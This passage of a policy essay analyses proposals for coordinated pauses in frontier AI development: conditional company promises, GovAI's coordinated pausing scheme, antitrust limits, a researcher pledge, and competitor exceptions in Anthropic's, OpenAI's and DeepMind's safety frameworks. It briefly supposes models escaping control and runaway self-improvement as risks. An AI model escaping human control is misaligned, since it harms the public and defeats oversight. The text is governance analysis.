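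Each term leaves something to argue about, such as how the auditor should treat a run that stays just under the limit, but the arguments are about particular facts. If Oxbow had merely promised to stop "if other companies act responsibly", no one could ever show that its managers had broken their word.

### Separate promises by each company

In the simplest design, which needs no joint contract, each company publicly commits to a step on condition that it gets assurance that the others will take it too, and explains what would count as assurance. This design suits any step that would be good if every frontier developer took it but burdensome and largely useless if only one did. Companies could first test the method on something less demanding than a pause, such as a delay before releasing a new model.

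Before a march in San Francisco in July 2026, Michael Trazzi, one of its organisers, said protesters wanted the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to promise to halt work on stronger models, provided that China and all the other big AI companies did the same. The demand specifies what would stop and roughly who must join, but not who would judge compliance or how the pause would end. A protest can reasonably leave those questions open, but the promise itself would have to answer them.

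Companies can make separate promises quickly, but the promises work only if their terms are compatible. Suppose Oxbow promises to halt training if Pell and Sorrel do, while Pell promises to halt releases if Oxbow, Sorrel and a fourth company do. All the companies could be sincere and still never meet one another's conditions. They can fix this by copying one another's wording, and after a few rounds they would in effect have negotiated an agreement.

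### The five-step coordinated pausing scheme

GovAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI, published a fuller design in 2023. Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, propose five steps:

1. Developers or outside testers check frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon.
2. If a model fails, its developer pauses work on that model and on similar ones.
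3. Other developers learn of the failure and pause work on similar models too.
4. The developer that found the danger contains the model, investigates it and adds safeguards, perhaps with outside help.
5. The developers resume once the models reach an agreed safety threshold.

The scheme combines an if-then commitment with a reciprocal one. If Oxbow's model fails a test, both Oxbow and Pell have to pause, even if Pell's own models have passed every test. Oxbow therefore has less to lose by looking for danger. If a failed test stopped only Oxbow, its managers would have a reason to test less rigorously or hide the result.

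Developers would pause training, delay releasing similar models, restrict access to those already in use, and stop publishing related research. Developers couldn't restrict access to an open-weight model, so Alaga and Schuett say participants should not release the weights of frontier models. They are less sure whether developers should also stop doing the related research, which would be harder to check.

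Alaga and Schuett want a high threshold for starting a pause because the measure is drastic, but not so high that a dangerous model fails to trigger one. They do not say how dangerous a capability must be to meet it. They suggest an even higher threshold for resuming, with harder and more varied tests.

They also leave open which models count as "similar". If Pell's best model is three months behind Oxbow's and doesn't count as similar, Pell can go on training until that model is just as dangerous, and Oxbow loses its lead. A company that is behind could therefore gain from a pause. Alaga and Schuett warn that if different auditors test different developers, companies that are behind might even try to trigger a pause to catch up.

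Alaga and Schuett describe four ways to run the scheme. Developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, which is the easiest to arrange and the least reliable. They could sign a contract with penalties, though Alaga and Schuett doubt they would sign, and a rich company might prefer to pay the penalty and continue. They could all hire the same auditor, who would run the tests, notify everyone of a failure and decide when work could resume. Or a law could require the tests and the pause, with a regulator in charge.

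Alaga and Schuett think the common auditor comes close to the best balance between what is desirable and what is feasible. It would apply the same tests to every developer and have enough access to detect at least some cheating, without making rivals open their laboratories to each other. Developers might still hesitate to give one organisation so much power over their revenue, and an irresponsible tester could do harm by drawing out the behaviour it was testing for.

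American competition law may be a bigger obstacle. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains that the Sherman Act forbids agreements in restraint of trade. Courts ordinarily treat a deal between competitors to limit output as illegal without considering the reasons for it, and a contract to pause could look like such a deal. Felstead considers the common auditor easier to defend because each company would sign separately, but one company's failed test would still hold back another's products.

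Even if a court considered the reasons, safety might not persuade it. Felstead recalls an association of engineers that defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected the defence. A court might decide differently about catastrophic AI risk, but a company that lost could owe three times the damages.

A company that decides on its own to pause runs little legal risk because there is no agreement. Commitments, notification, inspections and penalties make a joint pause more likely to hold, but they are also evidence of an agreement. Felstead thinks the cleanest solution would be a law requiring developers to stop when their models cross certain thresholds, since obeying a law is not a conspiracy.

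### A pledge for researchers

Employees could also start a pause, since companies can't train models without them. In May 2026, *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposed a conditional pledge for individual employees. Each signatory would promise to stop work on advancing AI models for at least K months if at least N employees at each frontier company signed.

The proposal deliberately leaves both numbers blank. Researchers would first say in a survey which version, if any, they would sign. The companies would be OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek, though the proposal leaves open whether a version without the Chinese companies would be worthwhile. Walking away could mean taking leave, striking, or coming to work but doing only safety research.

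Signatories would give their real names and prove where they worked, but a website would publish only how many had signed at each company, without naming the company. It would reveal the names if the pledge took effect. This way, researchers could say they were willing to stop without being exposed as the only one on their team to do so. Crowdfunding sites use the same principle when they charge backers only if a project reaches its target.

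Choosing N involves a trade-off. The pledge requires N signatures at every company, so the company with the fewest determines whether it takes effect. Suppose six companies have 100 signatories each and the seventh has 20. If N is 50, nobody stops, although 620 people were willing to. If N is 20, all 620 stop, but the seventh company loses only 20 researchers and may hardly slow down. Choosing K involves a similar trade-off, since a month may be too short to achieve much and a year too long for people to go without pay.

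Researchers would risk much more than their employers by signing a promise. They could lose their jobs, and those on certain American work visas would then have 60 days to find a new sponsor. Chinese researchers might also face government scrutiny. The proposal does not fully solve the problem of checking a signatory's employment without risking that the employer finds out.

A walkout may also achieve less as AI does more of the work. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's main codebase. One commenter on the proposal suggested that progress might depend more on computing power and data than on researchers. The person who replied conceded that researchers might be running out of time to have a major effect.

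According to the proposal, the pledge would have some benefit even if it never takes effect. A long list of signatories would be stronger evidence of concern than another open letter, and a short one would show that governments can't rely on the industry to restrain itself. But a sceptical legislator could just as well read a short list as a sign that the people who know the technology best are not very worried.

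### Why a promise might never take effect

A reciprocal promise can fail most simply if each company waits for the others to sign first. If none signs, none has acted inconsistently. In Gan's model, too, two countries may still race even when an agreement would make both better off.

However, signing first is much less risky than stopping first. If Pell refuses to sign, Oxbow is still racing and the total risk is still 18%. Stopping first for a limited time, by contrast, was justified only if it had at least a one in six chance of success. The promise might have other drawbacks, such as making investors nervous. If these lowered Oxbow's payoff by 0.2 points on the scale of the prisoner's dilemma, signing would be worthwhile as long as Pell was more than 10% likely to sign, because a joint pause would gain Oxbow 2 points. So fear of going first is a weak excuse for not signing if a company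 really wants a joint pause.

Another problem is that a conditional promise is easy to make, so a company can gain credit for one it never expects to keep. The company could agree to pause only if every developer in the world joins, or only under a kind of inspection that nobody has invented. After Anthropic raised the possibility of a coordinated pause in June, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American, "I don't think it's a genuine call to slow down." Anthropic had given few details of how the pause would work.

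Outsiders can test such a promise by asking the company what evidence would satisfy it and whether it is helping to produce that evidence. Anthropic says it will research how developers can check that others have stopped. It notes that earlier arms-control systems took decades to build and that there is much less time to build one for AI. A company that waited for near-perfect verification might therefore wait until the pause was no longer useful. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a one in three chance of detection was enough. If a company insists on near certainty, it should explain why it thinks its rivals are so strongly tempted to cheat, or how much harm a single undetected violation would do.

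A single company can also block a promise that takes effect only if everyone joins. Suppose Oxbow needs six other companies to sign and each is 80% likely to, independently of the rest. The chance that all six sign is 26%. If five are enough, the chance rises to 66%. In reality the companies would influence one another's decisions, so both figures could be too low or too high, but a rule that allows one refusal is much easier to satisfy.

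The company that refuses then keeps developing AI. Alaga and Schuett warn that one developer outside a voluntary scheme might be enough to cause severe harm. The risk depends on how far behind that developer is. If only Sorrel refuses, Oxbow and Pell can still pause together for several months before it catches up, and longer if Sorrel relied on copying them. In Gan's example, a leader with a six-month lead could pause for 12 months. The promise could let Oxbow and Pell resume when Sorrel came within a month or two of their level. If Pell refuses instead, Oxbow has only its three-month lead, and the pause is hardly different from a unilateral one.

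Irving's objection is about how companies make decisions. Oxbow's managers can pause alone by deciding only about their own work. To keep a reciprocal promise, they also have to judge whether Pell has really joined, whether its definition of a pause is close enough to theirs, and whether an unexplained data centre amounts to cheating. The evidence will usually be ambiguous, so Irving expects companies not to act on it. If the managers had to settle three such points and were 70% likely to settle each in favour of pausing, they would pause only about a third of the time.

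An outside judge, such as a common auditor or perhaps embedded evaluators, would help because Oxbow's managers would no longer be deciding a question in which they had so much money at stake. Irving's plan doesn't avoid the problem entirely. His developer resumes if nobody follows, so its managers must eventually decide whether a rival's partial or doubtful pause counts. But they would decide with their training runs already stopped, so any hesitation would prolong the pause, whereas under a reciprocal promise it would let training continue.

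Oxbow could combine the two approaches by stopping for a month while the auditor works out whether Pell has joined, then resuming if it hasn't. This would use up a third of Oxbow's lead over Pell, but its managers wouldn't need clear evidence about Pell before stopping.

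## What companies have promised, and the exceptions for competitors

Frontier developers have published if-then commitments, which tie their duties to what their own models can do, but none has signed a promise to pause if named rivals do. Several have since added clauses about competitors to their commitments, and a commitment with such a clause may not hold in a race.

### Anthropic's 2023 policy

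In September 2023, Anthropic became the first frontier developer to adopt a full policy of if-then commitments, the Responsible Scaling Policy. It set out AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. ASL-2 covered the chatbots of the time. ASL-3 was for models that could substantially help someone cause a catastrophe, and it required stronger protection against misuse and against theft of the model's weights. Anthropic had to pause if it did not have a level's safeguards ready before its models reached that level. The 2023 text describes this duty to pause as implied by the scheme, and GovAI reads it the same way.

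Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the original policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Some employees described it similarly. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, argued in October 2023 that such policies were a better kind of pause because they state in advance what would let development resume.

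Anthropic's promise always had exceptions. The 2023 version allowed the company to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. In October 2024, more than a year before the revision that made the news, Anthropic added a footnote containing a competitor exception with a much lower bar. If another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, or was about to, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards, on the grounds that this would add little to the risk. It would then have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate.

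Anthropic trimmed the policy in other ways, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level by the time it built models at the level below. In May 2025 it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard, which no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders stealing a model.

That same month, the if-then mechanism worked as intended. Anthropic could not rule out that its newest model had reached the ASL-3 threshold for biological weapons, so it switched on the ASL-3 safeguards, including classifiers that screen users' questions and the model's answers. Anthropic did not need to pause because the safeguards were ready. This is decent evidence that such a policy can make a company prepare, but little evidence of whether a company would stop if it were unprepared, since Anthropic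 never had to.

### The Seoul commitments

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which extended the idea to most of the industry. The signatories included Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and the Chinese company Zhipu, now Z.ai. Each promised to publish a framework defining the risks it would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the model's risks below its thresholds.

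The text contains no exception for competitors, so on paper many of the world's leading developers have promised to stop under some conditions, whatever their rivals do. But each company sets its own thresholds, runs or commissions its own tests and decides whether its safeguards are good enough. The commitments are voluntary, and breaking them carries no penalty. A company can also loosen its commitment by raising its thresholds or writing an exception into its own framework, and several have done so.

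### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic rewrote its policy on 24 February 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says of the industry-wide recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

The difference is clearest for AI that can automate AI research. Under the recommendation, a developer with such AI should make a strong argument that nobody, including a top-tier state, could use or steal its models to cause a catastrophe. That would probably require security at about the fourth of five levels on a scale from the research organisation RAND. Anthropic itself plans to run ambitious "moonshot" research projects on security, log all critical AI development and have AI search the logs for threats, test its models' alignment systematically,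 and get better at finding holes in its own safeguards. The plan mostly lists work to do rather than a result to achieve, so Anthropic could complete every item and still have a model that a foreign government could steal.

Anthropic's plan is firmer for biological weapons that already exist. It will maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, and it expects to keep meeting its own industry-wide standard. The company kept the safeguards it knows how to build, but now only recommends those it doesn't yet know how to build.

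Most of the other duties concern openness:

- Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months, explaining the dangers of its models and why it thinks the benefits justify them.
- An outside reviewer must examine the report if it covers a "highly capable" model and the public version leaves out important information.
- An outside party must check about once a year whether the company has followed the policy's main procedures.
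- Staff must have a way to report violations anonymously, and no contract may stop them from raising safety concerns in public.

Anthropic also set itself rules for using other companies' behaviour to justify continuing. If it judges that AI systems like its own pose a high risk, but goes ahead partly because rivals would create much of that risk anyway, it has to compare its safeguards with theirs, explain the benefits of continuing, and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, the report needs approval from the chief executive, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders that elects part of the board.

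This is a real check, because the company must write down its reasoning and defend it to people outside management, but it may not be a strong one. Mowshowitz (2026) studied the documents for Anthropic's stock market listing and concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust.

### Appendix A, clause by clause

The duty to delay remains mainly in Appendix A, "Commitments Related to Competitors", a table of three scenarios. Two of them apply only to "highly capable" models, defined in February as models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one year.

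The "Anthropic in the lead" scenario applies when Anthropic has developed such a model, or is about to, and has "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model". Anthropic must then make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay development and deployment until it can. This duty ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has "a significant lead".

This is a promise to give up a lead, much like Alexander's Plan C. The policy gives no number for "soon" or for a "significant" lead. If Amodei is right that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, the conditions may never be met.

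The commitment under "Competitors have strong safety measures" applies only if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has a highly capable model, or will soon have one, can argue convincingly that the risk is contained. Anthropic must then delay its own work until, as far as it can tell, it matches or exceeds their overall level of risk reduction. This works like a reciprocal commitment to a safety standard instead of a pause, and it no longer applies if even one competitor near the frontier can't make that argument.

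In the last scenario, "General upleveling", a rival adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost. Anthropic promises "a significant effort" to match it, but not necessarily a delay.

Suppose Anthropic has a highly capable model and one rival, a month behind, has poor safety measures. Anthropic's lead is too small for the lead commitment to apply, and the matching commitment doesn't apply because the rival isn't safe enough, so the appendix requires no delay. This situation worries people who argue against stopping alone, and it is also the most likely one, given how close OpenAI is and how badly every company scored for existential safety in the AI Safety Index.

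Anthropic can also continue when it is uncertain, because it has to delay only if it has "clear" or "strong" evidence about other companies' secrets. It concedes in the appendix that it will often lack enough information to tell whether a scenario applies. The 2023 policy instead required Anthropic to show that its own safeguards were adequate before continuing.

### Later versions and the threshold Anthropic says it has met

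Anthropic had revised the policy four more times by July 2026. Its policy page, updated on 2 December, still lists version 3.4, from 8 July, as the latest. The three scenarios are the same, but since April the introduction to the appendix has included a statement that Anthropic may also hold back models in other circumstances, and "would strongly consider pausing" to make them safer. This addresses the criticism that the new policy ruled out pausing unilaterally, but it commits Anthropic only to considering a pause.

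The definition of "highly capable" matters more, because it determines when most of the appendix applies. In version 3.4, the definition is met if Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress has accelerated dramatically, probably because AI is doing the research.

Dramatic acceleration means twice the normal rate of progress, either observed or expected. In Anthropic's example, developers in a normal year use three times as much computing power and make their methods three times as efficient, which together are worth a ninefold increase in computing power. Two such years would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), so the rate of progress has doubled if developers achieve that in one year. It must also be plausible that automated research caused much of the speed-up, and the trend must seem likely to accelerate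 further.

The July revision narrowed the threshold in one respect. It is not met if AI tools only keep progress steady as other sources run out, even if progress would be much slower without the tools. Anthropic's reason is that it wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and steady progress doesn't indicate that.

The threshold soon proved hard to apply. In August, Anthropic reported an acceleration of less than a factor of two. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed an unredacted version of the report. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but said those models might already have crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that, by METR's calculation, Anthropic's private figures implied a factor of 1.97. Most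 of the researchers involved, at both organisations, still leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed.

On 9 November, Anthropic published a safety document for its new Claude Mythos 5.2 in which it judged, with some uncertainty, that the model had not met the threshold. The next day, it told investors in a securities filing that the company had met it, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. Zinner points out that both can be true, since the first judgement is about one model and the second is about where the research is heading. Waiting for proof would also be a poor rule, because by the time a trend shows up in test results, the research behind it is months old.

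The two judgements leave it unclear whether Appendix A now applies. A model counts as highly capable if it crosses the threshold, and Anthropic says its newest released model hasn't. But the lead commitment also covers models that Anthropic "will imminently develop", and the company has just said it expects future models to cross the threshold. In November it was still "evaluating the implications". This may not matter much in practice, because neither the lead commitment nor the matching commitment seems to fit a close race with OpenAI.

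Anthropic has nevertheless held back more than its policy requires. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company has delayed pretraining until January and paused the general release of new frontier models until its classifiers against misuse improve. It will extend the training delay if it is unhappy with its progress by then. Mowshowitz had read the October filing to mean that Anthropic would accept embedded evaluators on its own but would pace development only along with the rest of the industry, yet a month later it was pacing development somewhat on its own. Amodei says the company hopes to formalise these steps over time. Until then, it can drop any of them without breaking a promise.

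### Why Anthropic changed it, and what critics say

Anthropic's main argument is about careless rivals setting the pace. In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) adds three practical reasons for giving up the old structure.

Anthropic's tests turned out to be ambiguous. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing doesn't show that the risk is high. Anthropic also supported a long trial in a real laboratory, and those results were unclear too. By the time such a study ends, more powerful models are available. Anthropic took precautions anyway, but it could hardly persuade governments or rivals to act on evidence its own staff found inconclusive.

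Governments had also done less than Anthropic hoped. It had expected demonstrations of dangerous capabilities to prompt collective action around the time a company could no longer cope with them alone. Instead, it writes, politics shifted towards competitiveness and growth.

The safeguards for later levels might also be impossible for one company to achieve alone. Anthropic cites RAND's judgement that RAND's highest security level, meant to stop the most determined attacks by the most capable states, is "currently not possible" and will probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have kept the old promise by defining the higher levels so loosely that it was sure to meet them, but it says this would have undermined the spirit of the policy.

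People who defend the change similarly argue that a policy the company would abandon under pressure is worse than a modest one it will keep, because outsiders might rely on the stronger promise and find out too late that the company won't keep it. Rigid promises about a fast-moving technology can also tie a company to measures that no longer help. On this view, Anthropic was right to admit the problem before it reached the higher levels.

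Critics call it a broken promise, and the charge is fair in one important sense. A company commits in advance so that it will be bound when stopping would put it at a disadvantage. Competition was already expected in 2023, and a promise to pause gives little protection if it lasts only until competition makes it hard to keep. The critics also doubt that reports and reviews can replace the promise, since a company can describe a risk candidly, publish an outside reviewer's objections and still continue training the model.

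The defenders are right that Anthropic was open about the change. It published the new text and its reasons, and it had not yet reached a point where the old policy required it to stop. It had always reserved the right to amend that policy. But the board can also change the new commitments after consulting the Trust. A rival deciding whether to trust a promise from Anthropic would have to consider that history, and the rival's own record is probably no better.

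### OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's exceptions

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's policy, the Preparedness Framework, tracks three kinds of danger: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. A model that reaches "High" capability in any of them needs adequate safeguards before release. A model that reaches "Critical" capability also needs them during development, and OpenAI promises to halt further development until it has worked out what those safeguards should be.

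The same version introduced a competitor exception. If another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements for that kind of danger. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and conclude that an adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the adjustment and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Because the exception covers Critical systems, it could in principle loosen the duty to halt.

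Google DeepMind's equivalent is its Frontier Safety Framework of May 2024. In the February 2025 version, the company says that some safeguards benefit society much less if only one developer adopts them. It therefore recommends them to the industry, and says its own adoption of the framework's protocols may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones. Anthropic took much the same approach a year later, at greater length and with more conditions.

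The wording of Meta's 2025 framework has a similar effect. Meta would stop developing a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack. If a rival has already released a model that enables the same attack, Meta's model would not uniquely enable it, so the commitment to stop would not apply.

Suppose a foreign company publishes the weights of a model with no working safeguards that can guide a novice through making a dangerous virus and can do most AI research by itself. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are each close to finishing a model with the same abilities.

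| Company | What the rival's release allows | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Continuing to develop and deploy a highly capable model without first showing that the risk is contained | Its ASL-3 protections against biological misuse stay. If it relies heavily on the rival's risk to justify going ahead, it publishes a comparison and needs approval from the board and the Trust |
| OpenAI | Weaker safeguards for the dangers concerned | It confirms the facts, finds no meaningful increase in overall risk, announces the change and stays more protective than the rival |
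| Google DeepMind | Not adopting some of the framework's protocols | The exception sets no specific conditions |

None of the three companies has to slow down or tighten anything. OpenAI's conditions are the most exact. One is that it stay more protective than the competitor, which is easy if the competitor has no safeguards. The condition about overall risk is more demanding, but OpenAI judges for itself whether it has met it. Anthropic keeps the firmest minimum against biological misuse. It has the least to relax on models that automate research, because its policy would not have required it to contain the risk in a close race.

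### When every company has an exception

There is a sensible case for an exception when the danger is misuse. If anyone can download a model that explains how to make a dangerous virus, Claude or GPT refusing to answer the same questions protects few people and hinders honest biologists. Relaxing the safeguards could add close to zero risk if the rival's model is as capable and as easy to use.

The reasoning fails when the danger is losing control of the model, because each company's model is a separate source of risk and the rival's recklessness doesn't make Oxbow's model safer. Suppose that every carelessly built model has an independent 10% chance of escaping control and causing a catastrophe. If a second company relaxes its standards, the total risk rises from 10% to 19% (1 − 0.9²), and with a third it is about 27%. The three policies don't draw this distinction in their exceptions, though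 OpenAI's condition about overall risk would rule out much of the harm if OpenAI applied it strictly.

Even for misuse, small increases in risk can add up. Suppose Sorrel releases a model that creates a 5% yearly risk of catastrophe. Pell then relaxes its safeguards a little, which adds half a percentage point, and announces that the effect is not meaningful. Oxbow compares its own half point with the new baseline of 5.5% and comes to the same conclusion. If eight companies do this, the total risk reaches 9%, nearly double the original, even though each company has followed its policy.

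A similar thing happens with safeguards. Suppose Oxbow normally blocks 95% of attempts at misuse, Pell blocks 90% and Sorrel blocks 10%. Under a rule like OpenAI's, Pell could drop to 40% and still be far more protective than Sorrel. Oxbow could then drop to 50% and still have the strongest safeguards of the three. How far companies with such a policy can lower their safeguards therefore depends on the company with the weakest ones, which may have no policy at all.

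Raising a safety standard again is harder than lowering it. Under its matching commitment, Anthropic would raise its standard for highly capable models again if every relevant competitor had strong safety measures. But if the competitors are all waiting for the same thing, no company improves first. Reciprocal promises to pause have the same problem, except that here the companies are waiting to restore safeguards they already had.

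The exceptions would be safer if a company limited them to misuse, measured the risk it adds against the level before any company relaxed its safeguards, and let an outside evaluator decide whether a rival's model is equivalent. An exception could also expire after 90 days unless the evaluator renewed it. OpenAI's and Anthropic's requirements to publish their reasoning are a start, because rivals and regulators would see when the first company relaxed its safeguards and could object before the next one followed.

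### Spoken promises

In September 2025, Michael Trazzi and Denys Sheremet went on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's office in London. They wanted its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, to state publicly that the company would stop developing frontier models if all the other major AI companies agreed to do the same. Guido Reichstadter, on hunger strike outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco, demanded that the company stop racing immediately. The London strikers were asking for much less, since Hassabis could have agreed without changing anything DeepMind was doing at the time. He did not make the statement during the strike.

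In January 2026, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, an interviewer asked Hassabis whether he would support a pause if every other company and country joined in. He said he thought so, and that he had long imagined the best scientists working together on the final steps to AGI, carefully and with the rest of society involved. But he added that it would not help if one company, or even the whole West, did this unless the world agreed on at least some minimum standards, and that international cooperation was difficult at the time.

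At the same meeting, Amodei said that he too would prefer slower progress, but that competition from China made it impossible. He suggested that if the United States stopped selling China advanced chips, the race would be mainly between himself and Hassabis, and he was confident they could work something out. His condition is narrower than Hassabis's, and it isn't obvious that OpenAI, xAI or Meta would go along. In November, according to Lotz, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared safety standards and limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence.

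These statements have some value. They show each executive that the others might prefer a joint pause to a race, which makes pausing more attractive in an assurance game. A chief executive who has publicly supported a pause will also find it harder to tell a legislator that the idea is absurd.

But Hassabis's answer leaves out almost all the terms a promise needs. "Everyone" could mean the five largest American developers or every government and company on Earth, and a single refusal would release him. He did not say whether DeepMind would stop its training runs, all its capability research or only its releases. He named no date or event that would start the pause, no one to check that the others had stopped, and no rule for ending it. He also did not commit to asking the other companies to join.

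Supporting a pause is also different from carrying one out. The hunger strikers asked Hassabis to commit his company to a pause, and four months later he gave only an opinion. The decision would not be his alone, because Google owns DeepMind and would have to agree to give up its next Gemini model.

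## Open letters asking everyone to stop, from 2023 to 2026

Hassabis would support a pause that everyone joined, but he did not offer to organise one. Since 2023, campaigners and employees have tried to start one with open letters to the whole industry or to governments. Suppose a group of scientists asks Oxbow, Pell and Sorrel to stop training on the same day. No company has to make the first offer, and none falls behind if all three comply. But the letter binds nobody, so Oxbow still has to guess whether Pell will stop. In an assurance game, a letter works if it makes each company confident enough that the others will stop. Oxbow would learn a lot about Pell's plans from the signature of Pell's chief executive, but very little from those of a thousand professors.

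### The March 2023 letter

OpenAI released GPT-4, the most capable model of its time, on 14 March 2023. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March, asked every AI developer to immediately stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. The letter called for the pause to be "public and verifiable, and include all key actors", and for governments to impose a moratorium if developers could not arrange the pause quickly.

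Developers and independent experts would use the pause to write shared safety protocols, which outsiders would audit. The protocols would have to ensure that any system following them was safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". Developers would also help policymakers set up new regulators, track large pools of computing power, write liability rules and fund safety research. Developers could keep improving and selling their existing models.

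Nine days later, the Future of Life Institute argued in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that the companies probably wanted a pause themselves but felt competitive pressure to keep training, and that a public commitment by all of them would relieve that pressure.

By then more than 1,800 chief executives and 1,500 professors had signed. The best-known signatories included Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who had also advised on the text. The institute now lists 31,810 signatures. Some early ones were fake because the letter leaked before the institute could check names. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign.

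Struckman and Kupiec (2023), in *Why They're Worried*, asked early signatories of the letter why they had signed. They emailed 143 people and heard from 37, so the sample is small and self-selected. Almost none of the respondents had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi signed even though he "disagreed with almost every line". Several wanted to alert regulators and the public, and one thought the letter gave companies "some cover" for being cautious. Another signatory, Benjamin Kuipers, doubted that a pause would happen, partly because the companies did not trust one another to stop.

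### No developer paused

In April 2023, Sam Altman told an audience at MIT that OpenAI was not training a successor to GPT-4. SiliconANGLE (2023) reports that he also criticised the letter for "missing most technical nuance about where we need the pause". According to The Decoder (2023), OpenAI had still not started training GPT-5 in June, while Google DeepMind was developing Gemini.

So for at least part of the six months, OpenAI, the leading company, may have been doing roughly what the letter asked, for its own reasons. This had no visible effect on Google. OpenAI had not presented it as a pause, said how long it would last or let anyone check. A developer that wants its restraint to influence rivals has to announce it and make it verifiable.

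Musk founded an AI company, X.AI Corporation, on 9 March, about two weeks before the date on the letter, according to a Nevada business filing reported in eNCA's *Elon Musk forms X.AI artificial intelligence company*. He launched xAI publicly in July. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of the rival company Inflection AI, told reporters that he looked "a little bit askance" at signing a call for a pause "while you're trying to accelerate your own effort" (Fortune, 2023).

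The pause would hardly have restrained xAI, which had no model close to GPT-4, but it would have held OpenAI back while Musk hired researchers and bought chips. Musk may still have been sincere, since someone can prefer that everybody stops and still want to compete if nobody does, which is how Alexander reasons about Plan C. But such a person's signature is no evidence that he would stop first, or even that he would stop when others did.

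The institute cited a more successful precedent from biology. In July 1974, the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Biologists largely complied until scientists agreed on safety principles at a conference in Asilomar, California, in February 1975. Berg and his colleagues were leaders in the field and put off their own experiments, whereas most of the people asking for a pause in 2023 had no training run to stop. Few laboratories could do the DNA work, most relied on public grants, and no company had billions of dollars at stake.

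### The objections in 2023

Margaret Mitchell, an AI researcher at Hugging Face, complained that it was unclear what counted as "more powerful than GPT4", according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. The institute replied that the pause could apply to training runs above a certain amount of computing power. Such a threshold was workable enough that President Biden used one in October 2023, when he ordered developers to report runs of more than 10²⁶ operations. President Trump later revoked the order.

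Enforcement was a harder problem. The institute wanted a verifiable pause but did not explain in the letter how to verify it. Its president, Max Tegmark, later argued that governments could monitor the few companies that make advanced chips and spot large data centres from space. But satellite images do not show whether a data centre's chips are training a new model or running an existing one for customers.

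Others thought the pause would mainly help companies that were behind. Spinellis, in *The hypocritical call to pause giant AI*, noted that the GPT-4 threshold effectively singled out OpenAI, and that many signatories worked for organisations that would gain time to catch up. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, opposed the pause "because it will simply benefit China", as Prakash (2023) reports in *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt doesn't support a 6-month A.I. pause*.

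The institute answered that six months was too short for others to catch up, and later events support this. Google announced Gemini Ultra, its first model to rival GPT-4, in December 2023, about nine months after GPT-4 came out. Anthropic took about a year, and the Chinese developers took longer. OpenAI's lead would have been smaller when the pause ended, but it would probably still have had the best model. The same answer would not work today, because the leading American companies are often only weeks apart.

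Eliezer Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought the letter asked for too little. In *Time*, he called for an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs. The institute conceded that the policy work on its list would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months", and hoped that a pause would build the political will to finish it. So even a successful pause would have ended with most of the work undone, unless the companies or governments had agreed to extend it.

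Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023), whose well-known paper the institute had cited, objected to the institute's priorities in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*. They argued that companies' decisions about AI were already harming people, and that regulators should concentrate on transparency, accountability and exploitative working conditions. The institute said it cared about those harms too. Still, the campaign lost some natural allies in the dispute, since these critics also wanted governments to restrain the companies.

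### Whether there was anything to do with the time

Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 "made little sense". He compares alignment research on the models of that period to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

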